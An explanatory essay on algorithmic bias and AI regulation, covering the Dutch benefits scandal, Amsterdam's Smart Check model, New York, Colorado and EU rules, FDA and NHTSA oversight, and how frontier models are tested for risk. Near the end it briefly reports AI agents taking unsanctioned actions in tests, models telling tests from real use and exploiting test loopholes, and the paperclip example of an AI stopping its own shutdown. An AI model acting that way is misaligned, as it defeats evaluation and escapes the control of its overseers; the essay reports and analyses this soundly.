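The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles in the hope of finding fraud in childcare benefits. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reprinted by the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

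Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that an algorithm played "a leading role". That may be true of who came under suspicion, although the total of 35,000 does not separate parents the algorithm picked out from those officials found in other ways. The algorithm's role does not explain why suspicion did so much damage. Families fell into debt because officials stopped payments and demanded money back, and for years officials and the courts read the law as requiring a family to repay a whole allowance over a small error. If the law had been milder, a false alarm might have meant only an afternoon of paperwork for a parent. But as the law was applied, even an algorithm with no ethnic bias would have ruined families, though probably different ones.

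Few agencies seem to have checked what their own models were doing. Lighthouse Reports says in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, its account of its methods, that Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its model for bias.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

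Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began to design Smart Check in 2019, a model that would screen every welfare application and pick out those worth investigating. Caseworkers did this job by hand. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular facts. It consulted academics, the firm Deloitte, and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council wanted the project stopped, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

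Lighthouse Reports obtained the results of the first version, broken down by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

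The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict. Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong than flags on non-Dutch applicants, but among applicants with nothing to investigate, those who were not Dutch were more likely to be flagged. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others were labeled worth investigating, so Chouldechova's identity makes some conflict unavoidable. However, those labels came from earlier investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned the same bias.

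The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight in training to past cases that had been worth investigating and more weight to those that had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost vanished, and the model seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

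Then, in mid-2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others and women 22% more often than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

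The model probably led to too many investigations because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, because there were so few applications and they were split into groups. The reweighting had also made the model less fair to parents, and nobody at the city had noticed because the city's bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

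After ending the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. The city's own analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners.

### Does human review catch the errors?

A common safeguard is to have a person check the system's recommendations. Psychologists have worried about this arrangement since the 1990s, when experiments in simulated cockpits showed that people with an automated aid overlooked problems the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. This tendency to trust a machine too much became known as automation bias. Clinics and welfare offices are very different from cockpit simulators, but the hospital and Amsterdam cases offer some evidence from real work.

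The hospital's doctors could have corrected the cost algorithm, because they saw information from patients' records and insurance claims along with the referral and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that, among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little, if any, of the algorithm's error. This does not prove automation bias, since enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and on which clinic a patient attended. The hospital also did not prompt doctors to consider patients who scored below the 55th percentile, however ill they were.

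Sepsis alerts create the opposite problem, because a busy nurse may learn to ignore them. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would need to follow up 24 of the new model's high scores at the best site, and 69 at the worst, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. They recommend silencing repeated alerts and planning in advance how staff will deal with false ones. If a hospital does neither, its staff may review very few alerts even though its policy requires human review.

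Amsterdam's safeguards were stronger than most. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check, one official checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias. These steps prevented flags from leading automatically to refusals, but did not make the flags more accurate. Their greatest value may have been that the officials' findings showed the city how often the model was wrong, and about whom.

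A reviewer reading one file at a time is unlikely to notice this kind of failure. A doctor who sees a Black patient with a score at the 50th percentile cannot tell that White patients with the same score are healthier. A caseworker cannot tell from one mistaken flag whether the system wrongly flags too many women. The pattern appears only when somebody collects many decisions, finds out what happened afterwards and compares groups. Usually only the organisation that runs the system has the data for this, and privacy law may stop it from sharing them. Amsterdam could not legally release its applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust the city's numbers.

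### Which failures come from narrowness?

The hospital algorithm's failure is the most closely tied to its narrowness. Its developer had to reduce "need" to a single number and chose cost, so the model could not prioritize patients who were ill but whose costs were low. Narrow training may also have contributed to the sepsis model's poor performance in new hospitals, but any model can do worse on people who differ from those in its training data.

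The other failures would have happened with any kind of system. Chouldechova's identity contains only rates, so it would still hold if a court replaced COMPAS with a large language model or a panel of judges. Dutch families would have owed the same sums no matter how they came under suspicion. A lack of sophistication was not the main problem either, since Epic's second sepsis model was much better than its first and still produced mostly false alarms.

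Because the hospital algorithm was narrow, with one output and a written target, Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the fault, change the target and measure the improvement. If a hospital asked a chatbot to choose the patients instead, the hospital might never specify a target, and researchers would have to infer from the chatbot's choices what it used as a measure of need. The bias could be just as large and harder to trace. A law that covered only narrow systems would miss the same harms when a general-purpose model made these decisions, and it would give hospitals and welfare offices a reason to switch to tools that are harder to check.

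## Why have rules for narrow systems been hard to write and enforce?

An obvious remedy in the hospital and welfare cases is to require whoever runs such a system to compare its results across groups and publish them. New York City has required this of employers since 2023, but few have published anything. Colorado passed a broader law and repealed it before it took effect. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards are not ready. American regulators of medical devices and cars have much longer experience, but they also struggle to learn how software performs once people are using it.

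### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applications. An employer that uses one to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

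The audit is a simple calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

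It is much harder to say which tools the law covers. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score 30% of the weight, and interviews and experience 35% each, would fall outside the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that two companies could use identical software and the law might cover only one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

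For the study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

An outsider cannot tell whether the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might use one in a way the rules exclude, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

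Employers have a good reason not to publish a bad audit, because anyone suing them for discrimination could use it as evidence, and federal regulators offer no safe harbour to companies that publish one. The researchers put the maximum fine for a full year of non-compliance at $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market have impact ratios below four-fifths, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. Selective publication would explain the difference, although the data cannot prove it.

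The audits that employers do publish are weak evidence. Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to find 116 of them, partly because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

Missing data was a more serious problem, since many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose that, in the example above, another 25 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. If they were all women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If they were all men, the two rates would be equal. A tool with a published ratio of 0.8 could therefore be one that selects women at a much lower rate than men, or one that selects both at the same rate. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted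 for missing data, they found that many of the audited tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

Auditors may also be unable to inspect the tool they are auditing. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's software and training data. The city placed the duties on employers because it has power over companies that hire in New York but little over software developers elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and produce results that can't be compared.

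### Enforcement that waits for complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, mostly by responding to complaints. This works badly when people do not know that software rejected them. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

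The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with the auditor's independence and the data used. But all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review covered only companies that had at least tried to comply.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Limited resources are a fair excuse, but the lack of evidence is less convincing because the department had hardly looked, and an employer's silence doesn't show whether it is complying. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively and rarely did.

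The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better tracking of complaints and more use of the city's own technology experts. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, note that the department declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. More staff would help with the backlog of doubtful audits, but the department would still have to find out which employers use the tools.

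### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Companies that used AI as a substantial factor in these decisions would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but publicly asked legislators to revisit it. They postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it, using a framework from a working group that Polis had convened. The new bill, SB 26-189, passed 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to Colorado Politics' *AI's rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026).

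| | 2024 act, never in force | 2026 act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; other discrimination law still applies |
| Company's own checks | Risk-management programme and annual impact assessment | Records kept for three years |
| Reporting to the attorney general | Self-report within 90 days | None |
| Rights of the person affected | Notice, explanation, correction, appeal | Notice, explanation within 30 days, correction, human review |
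| Defence for following a recognised risk framework | Yes, under certain conditions | No |

Colorado's 2024 bill already contained individual rights similar to those in the new law, so the new rights do not replace the old duties. Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* listed the earlier rights when the 2024 bill passed. Colorado kept the rights of the person affected, made some of them more detailed, and dropped the company's duty to look for discrimination in its own system.

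Those rights can correct some errors. If a lender has recorded the wrong income, a rejected applicant can have the record corrected and request a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision. But Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that applicants cannot demand that a score or prediction be corrected, and that a company must offer human review only to the extent commercially reasonable. These rights also would not have exposed the bias in the hospital algorithm, because nobody could have seen it in a single patient's record. An annual impact assessment might have found it, if the company had measured illness as well as cost.

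The act might not have covered the hospital anyway. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) says the act generally exempts organisations subject to the federal health-privacy law, including most hospitals and health insurers. According to the state's Department of Law, the act does not apply to state and local governments either, so a welfare office that built something like Amsterdam's model would have no duties under it.

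The new law still puts some pressure on companies to avoid discrimination. People can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) notes that the act sets out how courts may divide the blame between a system's developer and its deployer. The act voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto someone else. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties to disclose and explain, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

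In Colorado, as in New York, coverage depends on how much the software affects the decision. The tool must "materially influence" the outcome, which excludes trivial or clerical uses. In August 2026 the Department of Law proposed two alternative tests for material influence and asked the public which to adopt. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), under both tests a tool would be presumed to have influenced the decision if it scores an applicant, the decision-maker sees the score, and the outcome is consistent with it, unless the company can show otherwise. New York's rules have no such presumption. A Colorado employer that claimed its recruiters only glanced at the scores might need records to prove it.

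The final rules may differ. The department published a revised draft on 6 October, after more than 60 comments, and set a public hearing for 26 October. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a lawsuit pending in federal court in Colorado. At both sides' request, the court barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. As of late October, companies still had to comply from 1 January 2027, but it was unclear when the state would be able to penalise those that did not.

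### The EU's missing standards

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

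The official reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards, the conformity assessment system and the Commission's guidelines were all unfinished, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. Harmonised standards matter because the EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms. It requires, for example, that training data be sufficiently representative. A company that sells recruitment software cannot tell from this how many applicants from each group it needs in its data, or how to test for a shortage. A standard would give it a procedure, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to let companies have the standards before the duties apply.

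Without the delay, careful companies would have had to guess what the rules required, and some would have paid for compliance work that they later had to redo. Regulators would have had to fine companies for missing targets that nobody had defined.

But the delay leaves people whom a faulty system rejects for a job or a loan without the Act's protection for another 16 months. They can still use data-protection and discrimination law, but they will usually have to find the fault themselves. Some of the postponed duties also depend little on standards, so lawmakers could have started those on time and delayed the rest. For example, a provider can write down what its system is for, keep records of its operation and name the person who oversees it before a standards committee agrees on how to measure bias.

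The delay may also affect systems long after 2027. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the Act gives a grace period to systems already on the market when the duties begin. The duties generally apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years, while one that starts a month later has to meet them from the start.

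Privacy rules had been an obstacle to the bias checks that the EU AI Act was meant to encourage. A lender can hardly check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently if the law forbids it to record anyone's ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that an amendment in the Omnibus extends the legal grounds on which companies can process personal data to detect bias, which should make bias easier to find.

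### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medical devices before companies can sell them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports how few of the AI devices cleared by the FDA were tested for their effect on patients. Most of the devices went through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market and does not have to run a new trial on patients. The older product may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one, so a long series of devices can be cleared with very little clinical evidence.

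Software is harder to regulate because it changes often. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. That works for a scanner redesigned every few years, but it is slow for a model that could be retrained every few months. Since the end of 2022, Congress has therefore allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer states what it expects to change and how it will test the changes, and can then make them without a new application.

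Such a plan covers only changes to the software. A device can also become less accurate when its surroundings change, such as when a hospital buys new equipment or starts to treat different patients. The sepsis model described earlier needed very different alert thresholds at the Michigan and Georgia hospitals, though both ran the same product. No check before sale can find this kind of problem at every hospital, so regulators depend on reports from the hospitals and manufacturers that notice it.

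The main evidence about what happens to devices after approval comes from recalls. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), a median of 1.2 years after approval. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported study of clinical performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that missing information about such studies was one of the strongest predictors of a recall. Testing may prevent recalls, or manufacturers that skip clinical studies may be less careful in other ways. Either explanation would justify a closer look at devices submitted without a clinical study.

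A recall rate of 4.8% is hard to interpret as a measure of safety, partly because many of the devices were new and had had little time to fail. Devices can also be recalled for reasons other than wrong predictions. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* lists physical hazards as well as diagnostic errors among the causes manufacturers gave. Conversely, a model that misses more cancers in one hospital than in another may never be recalled if nobody compares the two.

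Even so, the FDA's system has one large advantage over New York's. The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, which allowed researchers to calculate a recall rate. No such list exists for hiring tools, so nobody can work out what share of them are biased, or even what share their owners have audited.

### Crash reports for automated cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no agency approves a new model before sale. They can send new driving software to cars that customers already own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore relies heavily on learning about problems once cars and software are in use. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving vehicles that drive themselves or have "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human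 driver stays responsible. According to IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by insurers, this is the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025 and requires less reporting. When a car with Level 2 assistance is towed after a crash, its manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless it also killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or set off an airbag. NHTSA wanted to reduce the work of reporting and concentrate on the crashes that matter most for safety. The change was part of a federal framework that, according to Sedgwick (2025), also aims to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and speed up the arrival of automated vehicles.

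In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but argued that the agency should have dealt with under-reporting instead of cutting requirements. Reports of minor crashes can help engineers find a fault sooner. For example, a car that brakes too late may damage only a bumper in nine crashes and injure someone in the tenth.

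More reports would still not give a reliable comparison between manufacturers. A carmaker can report only the crashes it learns about, and one whose cars send back detailed data will learn about more of them. Crash counts also mean little without the number of miles driven with the system switched on, so a company with a hundred reported crashes may have safer software than one with ten.

### The case for narrower rules

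Businesses called Colorado's first law unworkable, and the near-unanimous vote to replace it suggests that many legislators came to agree. The businesses had a point about the duty of care, because a tool usually cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, as Chouldechova's identity shows. An employer with a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would have had to guess which definition a court would apply, possibly years later. Companies had some way to reduce that risk before they lost the defence for following a recognised framework.

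Cost is another fair complaint, especially for small companies, because much of the work in an impact assessment is the same for ten decisions a year as for ten thousand. The 2024 act had an exemption for small businesses, which the 2026 act drops along with the heavier duties. Employers in New York who publish an honest audit take on a legal risk that less honest competitors avoid. A safe harbour for employers that publish a poor result and then fix the tool would probably produce more useful information than a larger fine.

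New York's experience suggests that lighter duties alone may not achieve much. Local Law 144 is already narrow, since it applies to one kind of decision, requires one main calculation, and does not forbid any result. Even so, researchers could find an audit for only about one employer in twenty. Narrower duties would not have changed this, because employers could already decide that the law did not apply to them, and anyone was unlikely to check.

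A cheaper improvement would be to make it easier to see where the law applies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository for audits, which would have saved them much of their search. If employers that used any scoring tool also had to file a short statement explaining why they thought the law did not cover it, a small city staff could check a sample. Colorado's proposed presumption would have a similar effect, since a company would need evidence that its software had not influenced a decision.

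These obstacles apply to both narrow and general-purpose software. If an employer asked a chatbot to rank applicants, the city would have just as much trouble finding out.

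## Why are general-purpose models assessed and regulated differently?

A law on hiring can treat an employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot the same way as one that uses a purpose-built scoring tool. Deciding what the law should require of the company that trained the chatbot's model is harder, because that company did not choose the applicants and may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers should generally regulate what people do with AI and only rarely the model itself. The opposing view is that training creates some dangers before anyone has decided how to use the model, so rules on each use come too late.

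### Four differences

Legislators wrote many AI rules with narrow systems in mind, and some make little sense for general-purpose models. New Mexico's House Bill 60, for example, would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" used to produce an output. A lender could list the twenty or so factors behind a credit score, but a language model learns from raw text, so its developer has no such list. Wang and colleagues attribute mismatches like this to four differences between narrow and general-purpose AI.

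General-purpose models have far more varied uses than narrow tools. Tools that score borrowers, screen tenants or rank applicants all help somebody make a decision, and they raise similar concerns about fairness, explanation and responsibility for mistakes, so one set of rules can cover them all. A general-purpose model can do these jobs, but it can also write children's stories with unsuitable content, draft legal documents that cite invented cases, and produce software with security holes. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make each of these uses risky. It can only be based on technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but provide little information about any particular harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is a poor target for regulation, and that rules aimed at it tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow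 in substance".

This argument works well for decision tools but not for narrow AI as a whole. A credit score, a chess engine and a protein predictor share no more risks than a children's story and a legal brief do, so "narrow AI" would be an equally poor target for regulation. A law on automated decisions works because it regulates the decisions rather than a type of AI.

General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. A narrow system has a stated task, a known range of inputs and a result that a second evaluator can reproduce. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. The scores may be weak evidence of how the model performs a real job, especially after a customer has given it new instructions or training. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor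 vetoed in 2024. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, when nobody yet knew how people would use it.

The third difference is that general-purpose models create legal problems that earlier systems rarely did. They can reproduce copyrighted work, make up libels about real people, imitate a voice for a fraudster, or explain how to make a weapon. Each problem falls under a different body of law, and experts in one may be of little help with another. But most of these problems come from generating content and have little to do with how general the model is. Software that only clones voices is narrow, for example, and a fraudster may find it more useful than a chatbot.

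Finally, with a general-purpose model, there are more companies between the developer and the person harmed. One company may adapt the model and another may build it into a product, whereas the developer of a narrow tool usually knows what it is for and often builds it with the customer. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a company could have foreseen, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. Under American law, a component supplier is also generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. To apply that rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the product. Once a customer has retrained a model, the court has to work out which company's changes led to the harm, which makes the case slower and more expensive.

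Narrow systems can have complicated supply chains too. New York employers leased hiring tools from vendors whose code the employers' auditors could not inspect, and hundreds of hospitals bought the same sepsis model. With general-purpose models, though, much more depends on a handful of suppliers. Wang and colleagues say these suppliers should not escape responsibility, because they control the systems they release and have great power over the companies that rely on them.

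### The case for regulating the model

The main opposing argument, made by Schwab and colleagues, is that a model gets its capabilities from training and every product built on it inherits them. A regulator who inspects one product may never see them, because that product may use only a small part of what the model can do. Their example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and the developer's safety work. If it can, people may produce such imagery wherever the model is available. Police can pursue each offender, but the developer can reduce the problem in all those places by cleaning its training data and blocking such requests.

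Rules on use also work best when there is an organisation to regulate. A bank has a licence, records and a reputation to protect. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help breaking into a power company's network has none of these, and breaking in is already a crime. Wang and colleagues point out that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by telephone. The comparison is weaker for a model that gives criminals expertise, which a telephone does not.

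Later refinement and better tools can add to a model's capabilities after training, so the capabilities a developer finds before release are closer to a minimum than a complete list. This weakens the case for relying on a single test before release. It does not weaken the case for giving the developer duties, because every customer will receive the capabilities the model already has.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Wang and colleagues accept that the risk of catastrophic or irreversible harm can justify rules on the technology itself. They compare such rules to nuclear safety, where regulators control materials and reactor design because penalties after a meltdown would be useless. The remaining disagreement seems to be about how severe and how plausible a harm must be before the developer has duties of its own.

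### How to test a narrow classifier

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans that show which borrowers defaulted. Its developers set aside 2,000 of these records, called a holdout set, and train a model on the other 8,000. They then use the model to predict which of the 2,000 borrowers defaulted and compare the predictions with what happened.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
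| Model predicted default | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| Model predicted repayment | 60 | 1,680 | 1,740 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The model was wrong about 60 borrowers who defaulted and 120 who repaid, so its error rate is 180 out of 2,000, or 9%. With a sample this size, chance is unlikely to have moved the figure by much more than one percentage point. Anyone with the same model and records would get the same result. A regulator could set a maximum error rate, ask for separate figures for men and women, and check whether the lender had complied.

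Even so, the error rate alone can be misleading. A model that never predicted default would be useless, but it would be wrong only 200 times, an error rate of 10%. The model in the table has an error rate only slightly lower, yet it catches 70% of the defaults. The error rate also counts all mistakes equally, although wrongly refusing a family a mortgage does more harm than wrongly refusing somebody a store card.

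The test has larger problems that choosing a different figure would not fix. It leaves out everyone the lender turned away, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. It also treats the recorded answers as correct, so it would not have exposed the hospital algorithm's bias. The held-out records come from the same lender and the same years as the training data, so they show little about how the model would perform in a recession or at another bank.

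### How to test a frontier model

Developers of frontier models can't use a holdout set to measure whether a model could help somebody black out a city. They usually begin with a scenario, such as an amateur attacking a power grid. They then decide what a model would need to be able to do to make the scenario much more likely, and set that capability as a threshold. To test for it, they may give the model written questions or a simulated network to attack, or compare people who attempt a task with its help and people who attempt it without. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it has promised, such as tighter security or a delayed release. According to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025.

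*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that the results of these tests do not measure risk. How much harm a capability leads to depends on who wants to misuse it, how hard they try and how well the target is defended. Many thresholds are also vague. A developer may promise to act if its model gives "meaningful uplift" to somebody building a weapon, but the phrase contains no number that an inspector could check.

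To get from capabilities to risk, some researchers divide a scenario into steps and estimate the chance of success at each. In one method that Jackson and colleagues review, researchers estimate the risk without AI from historical data and then ask experts how far a model with given test scores would change each part of the estimate. In its simplest form the calculation is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

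Imagine 100 criminal groups that each attempt two attacks a year. An attack has five steps, and all of them must succeed.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (without AI) | 3.1% | 6 |
| 60% (first expert's estimate with AI) | 7.8% | 16 |
| 70% (second expert's estimate with AI) | 16.8% | 34 |

The two experts differ by only ten percentage points on each step, but the second expert predicts more than twice as many successful attacks. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, although a group that is good at the first is probably good at the rest. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Dropping the assumption means estimating how each pair of quantities is related. Five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form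 45, and experts would have to guess most of these relationships as well.

A lender can find out within a few years whether its error rate was right. A risk model for frontier AI is much harder to check because there are few past attacks to compare it with. Databases of cyberattacks often record that an attack took place but not whether AI helped. As more attackers use AI routinely, it will also become harder for researchers to tell how successful those attackers would have been without it. There is even less evidence about loss of control. Schwab and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests. These reports show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common or harmful it would be in ordinary use.

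It is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may lack a capability in one test but show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in three of every 1,000 runs, a tester who tries 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while customers who run it a million times a day would see the behaviour about 3,000 times. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but the 2026 safety report says that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

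The 2024 paper therefore proposed that developers of frontier models be required to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft are. This would change what happens when tests are inconclusive, though it would not improve the tests themselves. Some companies already work this way. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A lender whose test is inconclusive can collect more loan records, but it would be irresponsible to wait for catastrophes to provide more data on frontier models.

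Both kinds of test leave out much of what happens after release. A frontier model could stay below every threshold for cyberattacks and weapons and still rank Black applicants below equally qualified White ones, because capability tests don't measure that. A hospital or employer that builds a product on the model still has to measure the model's errors in that product, using its own patients or applicants.

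### Sudden catastrophe and accumulated harm

Error rates and capability tests are also limited because they usually examine one system at a time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, on which no single system would look like a threat to civilisation. Many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the more familiar "decisive" route, an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's resources and stops anyone from switching it off.

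Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people stop trusting official information, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

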